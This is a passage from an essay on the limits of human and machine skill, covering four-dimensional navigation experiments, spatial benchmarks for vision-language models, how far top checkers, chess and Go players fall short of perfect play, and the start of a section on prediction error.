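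Psychologists have tested whether people can also learn to get around in four dimensions without calculating. The best-known attempt is Aflalo and Graziano's *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008). Five adults played a maze game on their own computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. They could choose whether to practise on two-, three- or four-dimensional mazes.

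Each maze was a single corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. The program drew the scene on a flat screen by following light rays in straight lines, as it would for a three-dimensional scene. As an extra cue, things further towards hot looked redder and things further towards cold looked bluer.

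A four-dimensional wall has to block movement at every "temperature", the fourth dimension, so it is a cube where an ordinary wall is a square. An ordinary closed room would not hold a person who could take a small step towards hot, just as a line drawn around an ant would not hold it if it could leave the paper. A bend towards hot looked like a dead end to a beginner.

Players could move only forwards or backwards, so to follow a bend they had to turn until the next stretch lay straight ahead. This kept them from treating the fourth dimension as a separate reading alongside an ordinary maze, because a corridor that first led towards hot lay straight ahead after one turn. At the end, players had to aim a crosshair straight at the entrance, which was out of sight behind three bends. The program then told them how many degrees they were off. Random pointing gives an average error of 90°.

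An error well below 90° doesn't prove that someone can navigate in four dimensions, because three-dimensional skill alone would reduce the error considerably. To find out by how much, Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player with perfect three-dimensional skill and no four-dimensional skill. The four stretches of corridor ran along four different dimensions. The simulated player ignored the first stretch and kept track of the other three, so it pointed to the start of the second. If every stretch has length 1, the true direction home has four equal parts, and the player's answer has three of them. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 3 ÷ (√4 × √3), or √3/2, so the player is off by 30°. In the actual mazes, the stretches were three to six blocks long, and the simulated player's average error was 28°. Aflalo and Graziano took this as the best that three-dimensional skill alone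 could achieve, and counted only a significantly lower error as evidence of four-dimensional skill.

Four of the five people got there.

| Player | Four-dimensional mazes played | Total minutes | Average error, first ten | Average error, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° |
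| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° |

These errors are not much worse than the same people's errors in three-dimensional mazes, which ended between 6.6° and 17.0°. Two players finished with lower errors in four dimensions than in three. Improvement also came in jumps. The first player's error fell to about 46° within 20 mazes, stayed there for well over a hundred more, and then dropped quickly. The third player made the same jump at about the thirtieth maze. The fifth player stopped improving at exactly the level that three-dimensional skill could explain, and it is unclear whether more practice would have helped.

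Aflalo and Graziano concluded that the brain's machinery for navigation can apply general rules about distances and turns to unfamiliar kinds of space, rather than being a fixed map of three-dimensional space. An older experiment at the University of California, Irvine, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, people walked through a few connected four-dimensional rooms and then estimated the direction and distance of the first one. Everyone improved, but only two people showed that they could take every kind of four-dimensional turn into account.

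### A shortcut through the maze

The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that players could find the way back by algebra, without any inner sense of four-dimensional space. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, a review of this research by Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), lists the objection among the field's unsolved problems. Aflalo and Graziano had responded to a similar worry before Wang's objection, arguing that no simple trick would work because every turn mixes the dimensions together.

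That is true in general, but in these mazes the entrance always lay behind the player and in the direction of each turn they had taken, as long as they made no unnecessary turns. After someone turns right, the corridor that was behind them is on their right. A later bend up or towards hot leaves it there, and each maze had only one bend of each kind. After bends to the right, up and hot, the entrance was therefore to the right, up, hot and behind.

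A player who noticed this could ignore the lengths of the corridors and turn about 135° to the right, then 35° up, then 30° towards hot, using left, down or cold instead where the bends required it. If all the corridors are equally long, this points exactly at the entrance. With lengths that vary as they did in the experiment, the average error is between 12° and 15°, slightly better than three of the four successful players managed.

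So an error below 28° rules out one strategy but not others. The researchers did not know what strategies people used, and nothing in the results shows that anyone found this rule. A sudden improvement after a long plateau could come from an insight into four-dimensional geometry, but it could just as easily come from discovering a trick, especially when the program reports the error after every attempt. Only the third player's error of 7.6° is clearly too small to come from fixed turns. Even that player needed to remember only four lengths and which way each one pointed, which is about as much as working memory holds.

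A better test would use corridors that bend several times in the same pair of directions, so that earlier stretches keep changing their position relative to the player. The fixed rule would then fail, but someone who understood the space intuitively should do almost as well as before.

### Distances, volumes and moving shapes

Other researchers avoided the feedback problem by not telling people how well they did. In a 2009 experiment by a group that included Wang, four adults used virtual reality to examine four-dimensional relatives of the tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. They saw each object one three-dimensional slice at a time, as if walking through it along the fourth dimension. (A creature living in a sheet of paper would similarly see a ball passing through the paper as a circle that grows and then shrinks.) They then judged the distance between two corners, or an angle.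 Their answers rose and fell with the true values, which, according to Ogmen and colleagues, accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the condition.

The group concluded that people used visual imagery rather than algebra, though the imagery was primitive and short-lived. But a length has only one dimension and an angle lies in a plane, even in four-dimensional space. A person can estimate a length by noticing how far apart two corners look in three dimensions and how far apart they are along the fourth, and knowing that the length increases with both. These estimates could correlate well with the true lengths even if the person had no sense of the whole object.

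Wang designed a new experiment to address this criticism and published it in 2014. She asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the amount of four-dimensional space inside an object. For a four-dimensional box, it is the product of the four side lengths, so doubling every side multiplies it by 16. The participants watched each object rotate and received no feedback. Their estimates again followed the true values, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73. Unlike length, hypervolume is specific to four dimensions, so this is a better test. But objects with more hypervolume also tend to look bigger in their three-dimensional projections, and other researchers have disputed whether the task requires a four-dimensional representation.

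Takanobu Miwa and colleagues let 12 people explore a hypercube in virtual reality for up to three hours before testing them. Eight then visited at least 70% of a series of checkpoints in four-dimensional space, three did poorly and one dropped out. In another test, participants saw several views of a hypercube whose eight sides had different colours, and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven of the 12 scored at least 70%. People can also partly solve this test by elimination. No view from outside shows two opposite sides at once, so any colour that appears with green can't be the answer.

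*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to ordinary seeing. When a wire cube rotates, its shadow on a wall changes shape, but people readily see a solid object turning. The three-dimensional projection of a rotating hypercube changes shape in a similar way. Participants in virtual-reality headsets saw two moving objects, one rigid and one bending as it turned, and had three seconds to decide which was rigid. Six students took part, including an author of the study. The researchers excluded one student who scored only 55%, when guessing would give 50%.

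With the headset fixed, the remaining five showed no significant difference in accuracy between cubes and hypercubes. When they could move their heads, they were right about 97% of the time with cubes and 91% with hypercubes. This difference in accuracy just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they were significantly slower with hypercubes. He and colleagues emphasise how similar the results were. But a test with five people can easily miss a real difference, and the second experiment suggests there was one. The participants hardly improved between sessions, so they may have been using visual cues they already knew how to use, such as a wobble that looks wrong. He and colleagues call the ability "3 1/2 D perception", because they have no evidence that anyone experienced a hypercube as a complete four-dimensional object.

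The largest of these experiments, which appeared in December 2025, is the least encouraging. Twenty people aged 17 to 80 completed five sessions at home. In each session, they spent ten minutes turning a cube to match as many targets as they could, and ten minutes doing the same with a hypercube. By the fifth session they completed an average of 8.6 more cube matches than in the first, but only about half a match more with hypercubes. A hypercube gain at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if practice made no difference, so it is not statistically significant. Four people averaged around three hypercube matches per session, and the other 16 averaged fewer than one.

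Part of the difference comes from the task. A cube can sit in 24 orientations that line up with its starting position, and a hypercube in 192. The hypercube also needed 12 keys instead of six. People who began practising on the day they watched the instruction video improved significantly with hypercubes, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose that comparison while analysing the results. Fifty minutes is also very little practice, since most people in Aflalo and Graziano's experiment needed three hours or more.

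These six experiments had about fifty participants in total, not counting the earlier work at Irvine. That is enough to show that some people can learn some four-dimensional tasks, but not enough to estimate how many could, or how good they might become after years of practice. Nobody has tested people who grew up with four-dimensional games, for example.

### Picturing, judging and calculating

People who disagree about whether humans can "understand" four dimensions are often talking about different abilities. One is picturing a hypercube as completely as a cube. Some mathematicians report something like this, but no experiment has confirmed it. Another is judging by trained feel, which lets a person say quickly and fairly accurately which way the entrance lies, or whether two objects match, perhaps without knowing how they do it. A third is calculating, as in the puzzle about spheres.

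Skill can develop without the matching experience, as Ogmen and colleagues illustrate with classic experiments in which people wore glasses that turned everything upside down. The wearers adapted well enough to ride a bicycle through city streets, but in general the world did not come to look the right way up. A player in a four-dimensional maze might likewise learn to point accurately and still see only a confusing pattern of red and blue lines.

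The argument from limits depends on a difference in trained judgement. It is about what minds can accomplish, so a mental picture matters only if it leads to better answers, and a machine could answer every question about hypercubes correctly without one. Calculation is also weak support for the argument, because people can calculate in four dimensions with a pencil, and their slowness at it is the same slowness they show in long multiplication. The relevant question is whether a mind as fluent in four dimensions as people are in three would do better at something that matters.

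The matching experiment is the best evidence for such a difference, because the same people did the same task in three and four dimensions. It shows a large gap after little practice. Aflalo and Graziano's results suggest that practice can nearly close the gap for one task, if their players were doing what they seemed to be doing. Either way, thinking in four dimensions is a better example of something people had no evolutionary need to do, and do slowly, unreliably and only after training, than of something they can't do at all.

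The case that a better feel for four dimensions would help people think is weaker than the case that more working memory would, since Halford's graphs showed people failing at a reasoning problem as the number of variables rose. Problems with many variables are problems in high-dimensional spaces, and a patient with forty test results is a point in forty dimensions. But someone who could picture four dimensions would be hardly any closer to picturing forty, and statisticians already handle forty by calculation. The benefit would more likely be in guessing theorems, which geometers often do from a picture before they prove them. Someone who could picture four dimensions might make good guesses that other people miss. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

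### Programs and pictures

A fourth coordinate adds very little computation to an ordinary program. Computing a distance means squaring four numbers instead of three. Rotating a point with the standard method takes 16 multiplications instead of nine, and even in a hundred dimensions it takes only 10,000, which a laptop finishes in a small fraction of a second. A program can solve one of Aflalo and Graziano's mazes by adding up how far it has gone along each of four directions and pointing back the other way, with no error beyond rounding.

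Successful players still missed by 8° to 17° when pointing, so that is how much they could improve. In matching hypercubes, people could improve mostly in speed, since a program can work out the required turns almost instantly, while the best people managed about three matches in ten minutes.

Some problems get harder for people and machines alike as the number of dimensions grows, because the space contains more points to check. A grid with ten points along each side has 1,000 points in three dimensions, 10,000 in four and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred, which is more than any computer could ever check.

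These programs also start with a large advantage, because someone has already described the scene to them in numbers. Vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, have to work out the shape of an object from a picture. They have been far worse at this than people, even in three dimensions. (When developers of such models speak of "4D", they usually mean three dimensions of space plus time. *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026), for instance, has about 40,000 questions on matters such as how objects move and change, and none of its models matched people overall.)

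In *PURESPACE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues showed models a block with a stepped surface and asked them to pick out the same block after a turn, its view from above, or the piece that would complete it to make a cube. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, answered 39% of the easier questions and 35% of the harder ones correctly, while people scored 97% and 94%. When the researchers added a separate network that converted the picture into a list of heights and coordinates, GPT-5's scores rose to 95% and 81%.

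Li and colleagues infer that the models have trouble with seeing rather than reasoning. Their evidence doesn't quite separate the two, because their system also used graphics software to turn the block and draw the result, so the language model only had to find the answer that matched the drawing. The experiment shows that a model does well when ordinary programs do both the measuring and the rotating.

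*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and people judge rotation from pairs of photographs of household products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 could nearly always tell whether the object had turned, but when asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 89% for people and 33% for guessing. People picked the exact angle from nine options only 56.5% of the time, but their wrong answers tended to be neighbouring angles, such as 45° for 30°. Three smaller models that the researchers examined closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° more than nine times out of ten, even without the pictures.

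Even so, the information was often present inside these models. Wang and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it estimated the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its hardest task for machines was to count the blocks of each colour in an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. People did this correctly 93% of the time, and the best model 7%. A classifier using one model's visual signals got 65% of the objects right, while the model itself got 3%. After training on 800 examples, the same model reached 69%.

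These results suggest that the weakness comes from the models' training, and that developers could fix much of it. The best models still did better than people on two of the study's 13 tasks, including judging whether an object would fit in a container.

The strongest recent evidence comes from *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose October results include GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of autumn 2026. The task is similar to the hypercube experiment, but with one fewer dimension. The model sees an unfamiliar solid object and a target silhouette, and has to turn the object until its silhouette overlaps the target by at least 90%. At each step it chooses a direction and an angle of 1°, 5°, 10° or 30°, then sees the result. The model can make at most 48 decisions, and the test ends early if it stops making progress.

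GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of 100 tasks. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did best with 17, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved none. Twenty undergraduates attempted 20 tasks each and solved them all. In individual moves, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a direction that could bring the object closer to its target orientation only 59% of the time, compared with 84% for the students and 54% for random choices. The students were also more willing to briefly reduce the overlap between the silhouettes if the turn brought the object closer to the right orientation.

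Newer models do much better on some other spatial tests. On Snorkel AI's *snorkel spatial*, a set of problems on a two-dimensional grid, GPT-5.4 scored 99%, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and between 15% and 45% for many other 2025 models. On the 80 questions of Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 94% and Claude Fable 5 scored 89%, both among the leading models. A grid is easy to describe in coordinates, which a model can reason about step by step, as it would in algebra. Turning an irregular solid to match an outline is much harder to put into words. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (June 2026) likewise found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the previous year's models had failed, but still rated their geometric reasoning as "on par with young children".

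Models' high scores on these tests call for the same caution as the human results. In an experiment reported in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), a model that could rotate an object freely with a software tool reached 97.5% on a three-dimensional rotation test. It did this by comparing flat images until two of them matched, a shortcut similar to the one people can find through the maze.

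Ma and colleagues also tested a simple program that knew the object's true orientation and always chose the turn that most reduced the remaining error. It solved all 100 tasks in about eight turns each, while the students needed about 16, so the results on vision-language models don't show that human spatial skill is close to the best possible.

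## Chess, Go and checkers: how far the best players are from perfect play

Board games show most clearly how far players are from optimal, because perfect play can be defined exactly and sometimes found. Chess, Go and checkers involve no dice or hidden cards, and every game has to end, so each position has a true result that holds if neither player makes a mistake. These results can be found by working backwards from finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the true result.

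Perfect play is hard to compute because these games have so many possible positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰, chess between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers have therefore solved checkers from its starting position, but only a small part of chess and very little of Go. Where perfect play is unknown, the strongest programs provide a lower bound on how well the game can be played. The gap between the best human players and perfect play differs greatly among the three games.

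### Checkers

Marion Tinsley was probably the greatest checkers player ever. He lost seven of the thousands of tournament, exhibition and casual games he played in the last 45 years of his life (Schaeffer, 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). Two of those losses were to Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began building in 1989.

Tinsley's record makes him look slightly closer to perfection than he was, because a mistake loses a game only if the opponent exploits it, and most of his opponents were just trying to draw. Chinook tested him harder in a 14-game match in 1990, in which he won one game and drew the other 13. In the game he won, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." The program was searching 20 moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Tinsley wrote afterwards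 that by the next move he had seen through to the end of the game. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find its mistake.

Tinsley and Chinook played for the world checkers title in London in 1992. Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws, though one of his wins was a forfeit in a drawn position. When they met again in 1994, Chinook had a faster computer and a much larger store of opening moves. The first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he felt ill. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died the next year, so nobody knows which of them was better by 1994.

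Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They first calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, 39 trillion in all. Then they searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions they had already calculated.

The forward search could skip most positions because proving that Black can avoid losing requires only one suitable reply to each move White might make, and the same is true with the sides reversed. With this saving and the tables, the search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, far fewer than the number of positions in the game. The computation ran on dozens of computers for much of 18 years. It produced a strategy that never loses from the starting position, but doesn't give the best move in every possible position.

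Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, the only errors they found were unimportant ones in the human work. So people had essentially found perfect play in the openings they had studied most, but they were less reliable elsewhere. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted this in less than a second. Chinook's programmers also corrected several hundred positions in a database of opening play, mostly because somebody had overlooked a way to draw.

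A program could play only slightly better than Tinsley. By the mid-1990s, making Chinook search more deeply hardly improved its play. In 2004, two of the strongest checkers programs played 624 games against each other and drew 620 of them.

Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but some drawn positions are much harder for a person to hold than others. Before the 1994 match, Chinook beat Derek Oldbury, who had become the official world champion, by three games to none with nine draws. In all three wins, the program had already calculated that the position was drawn, but it kept choosing moves that made the draw hardest to find until Oldbury made a mistake. A player can therefore still get better at beating people, even in a game where nobody can do better than draw against perfect play.

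### Chess

Nobody can work backwards from the end of a chess game to the beginning, but tables now give the true result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. In 1977 the American grandmaster Walter Browne used a queen against a rook, which textbooks treated as a fairly routine win, to play a program by the computer scientist Ken Thompson that defended with the help of such a table. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Perfect play would have won in 31, but Browne failed to win in 50. After studying the ending he tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

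The tables also corrected a belief that chess writers had held since 1851, that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by setting up a particular defensive formation. Thompson's calculations showed in 1983 that the bishops can break this formation and nearly always win, although this can take 66 moves. The seven-piece tables contain a forced win that takes 549 moves. Strong players can't explain most of the moves in these long wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would play such positions no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

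That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it rarely matters, because these endings seldom come up and the 50-move rule would turn many of the longest wins into draws in a tournament. The textbooks were much more accurate about common endings, such as king and pawn against king. People had worked out the positions they often met, as they had in checkers.

Evidence about the game as a whole comes from matches and ratings. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. In the second game, the computer gradually built up an advantage and prevented any counterplay. This surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, as Gobet and Sala recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019). In 2006 the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program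 running on an ordinary desktop computer. In one game he overlooked that he could be checkmated on the next move. No world champion has played a major match against a program on equal terms since.

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

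where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Recent world champions have had ratings between about 2,750 and 2,850, and the usual lists put the best engines (chess programs) at around 3,600. A gap of 800 points gives 1 / (1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. The champion could expect one point from a hundred games, for example by drawing two and losing the rest. In the mid-1990s Chinook's rating was 80 points above that of the best active human checkers player, which corresponds to an expected score of only 0.61.

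The figure of 800 is rough, because engines get their ratings by playing each other and rarely play people in serious games. It also measures the gap between people and engines, which is smaller than the gap between people and perfect play. However, the best engines may already be close to perfect play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and the best engines nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from deliberately lopsided openings so that some games have a winner.

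### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and they capture stones by occupying all the empty points next to them. A weaker player can take a handicap by placing two or more stones before the game begins. The number of handicap stones the best human would need against a perfect player is therefore a natural measure of how far the best human play is from perfect.

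Before 2016, a common saying was that a top Go professional would need a handicap of about three stones against God. So professionals thought they were fairly close to perfect play. Programs seemed to be no threat, since earlier ones had beaten professionals of the highest rank only when given handicaps of four or five stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. The program, which had been trained partly on human games, estimated the probability of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to Brinkmann and colleagues' *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022).

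A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Gobet and Sala point out that the self-taught AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. If Master had been close to perfect, no successor could have beaten it by that margin. Under the Elo formula, a score of 89% corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 360 points.

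*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185 and notes that no human has exceeded 3,900. With a gap of 1,285 points, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Nobody has checked this estimate by playing the games, and it comes from chains of matches between programs. Elo gaps in Go and chess aren't directly comparable, partly because many chess games end in draws, which keeps expected scores closer together.

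Handicap games give a more concrete answer. On one online server, professionals can play the program FineArt with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 or 19 points of territory. They get one minute per move. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players.

With two handicap stones and more time, a top professional can beat a strong Go program. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a free program built on the same methods as AlphaGo Zero. He received two stones and a time advantage, which the organisers intended to make the chances roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). He lost the first game but won the second by 4½ points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (Cheon, 2026, in the Korean newspaper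 *Segye Ilbo*). He then won the third by 11½ points (Kwon, 2026, also in *Segye Ilbo*). In that last game he had five hours and the program had 20 seconds per move (0dev, *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*).

Three games are too few to determine the right handicap precisely. But if two stones and a lot of extra time make an even match against an imperfect program, the old guess of three stones against God was sensible and may have been too low. Ke's remark seems too harsh if the gap is measured as a share of the board, since 18 points is only 5% of the board's 361 points. But a player who is reliably 18 points worse will lose practically every game.

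### What players learned from the programs

People have been studying the programs' play for ten years, so we can ask how much of the gap human players can close. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo rated best. If those figures were 49% and 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

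The quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs that anyone could use. Professionals had been studying full-time throughout those 66 years, so they seem to have stopped improving well short of perfect play without realising it.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that made it differ from every game on record. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which made new moves almost as good as the others. Players also made their first new move earlier in the game. Because a professional makes 30 of the first 60 moves, an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an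 opponent who hadn't improved.

Some of the improvement surely came from memorising the programs' moves, but players also learned something they could apply to new positions. The researchers found a similar rise in quality when they left out the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and by that stage 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

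A weakness of the study is that it used KataGo as the judge, and many of the players had trained with KataGo or similar programs. Players who picked up its preferences would score better, even where those preferences were mistaken. This probably doesn't explain much of the rise, given how often those preferences win games. There is separate evidence that access to programs made the difference. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study of Korean players doing military service, who could not use the new programs and did not improve significantly, unlike their peers. In another study it describes, the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off, and younger players gained the most.

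In chess, researchers have tried to extract a program's ideas and teach them directly to people. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess by the same method that AlphaGo Zero used for Go. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the activity of its neural network. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and treated any simple pattern of activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line as a possible concept.

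To find which of these patterns could be taught, the researchers showed examples of each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and tested it on new examples. They discarded 97.6% of the patterns this way. They then removed the 27% of the remaining patterns that described human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

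| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. That pawn move weakened the king's position enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmasters found these combinations surprising, even though provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. One called a similar plan "not natural".

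The experiment is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. It had no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games, so the improvement could have come from a general hint to look for strange moves. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The low starting scores are also a poor measure of how grandmasters usually play, because the researchers deliberately picked positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

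### Ideas or search speed?

A program might beat people because it judges positions better or because it examines far more of them. Deep Blue relied mainly on examining more. AlphaZero is harder to classify. In a match reported in 2018, it convincingly beat Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. Its better judgement made up for a thousandfold disadvantage in speed. But it was still far faster than any person, who is unlikely to examine more than a hundred positions in several minutes.

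DeepMind ran a more direct test with AlphaGo Zero. When the network chose moves without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional but well below the best human players. With search, its rating was 5,185, so looking ahead added more than 2,000 points.

The contributions of search and the network are hard to separate completely, because the network learned from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves than the network had first suggested, then adjusted the network to choose those moves immediately. Human intuition may develop similarly. Tinsley said he just "knew" the right move, and Schaeffer attributed this to years of intense study.

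Evidence from human players suggests that programs were better because of both their speed and their ideas. Professionals improved quickly by studying the programs' games, after decades of standing still, and such study should have helped very little if speed were the only advantage. But ten years of study should also have closed most of a gap that consisted only of ideas, and Shin Jinseo still needed a two-stone handicap. Search probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. It is also the part people are least able to learn, because a player who looks ahead has to keep track of imagined positions in a working memory that holds only a few items.

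McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network had learned many concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. People had evidently found much of what is worth knowing about chess. But the overlap may be incomplete. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to determine its moves. The deeper layers might contain ideas that people lack, or they might store the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

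### Beating a superhuman Go program

Programs that beat every human can still be far from perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo on Go positions for which an exact solver could find perfect play. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its games against the solver.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They gave this adversary access to a fixed copy of KataGo, with no limit on practice games. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

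The adversary won with a simple method. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost dozens of stones at once. A reasonably good human player would have seen the danger many moves earlier. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

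The adversary could win even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human. More search can make up for small errors in the network's judgement, but it helps much less when the network is confidently wrong about the positions that matter. KataGo's network probably misjudged the rings so badly that the search kept rating dangerous lines as harmless.

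KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked by training new adversaries against the improved versions. One adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added that adversary's positions to the training too, and the researchers trained another adversary, which made KataGo form a bigger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

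The defences had helped, since 56% is much less than 97%. But under rules that exclude draws, the starting position is a win for one colour, so a perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than half against an adversary whose traps, according to Tseng and colleagues, are all easy for a human to handle. The researchers also tried retraining KataGo through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its network with one of a different design, but new adversaries beat both versions.

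## Predicting words and events: where the ceiling may be close

Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, because nobody can know for certain the next word in an unfamiliar text or the winner of a close election. Average prediction error therefore has a floor that no intelligence can get below with the same information. People are still well above that floor when they predict words. The gap is much harder to measure for elections and wars, but two prominent sceptics about superintelligence think people have almost no room to improve there.

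### Uncertainty and shortfall

A good predictor of text gives a probability to every word that might come next. The standard penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a word given a probability of 50% and 2 bits for one given 25%. The average penalty over the words in the text is the predictor's cross-entropy, which AI developers also call its loss.

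Suppose that customers at a café order tea half the time, coffee a quarter of the time and water a quarter of the time. A predictor who knows this has an average penalty of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, or 1.5 bits. A predictor who gives each drink a third pays log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, every time. No choice of probabilities averages less than 1.5. In general, if *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the predicted ones,

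−Σ *p* log *q* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

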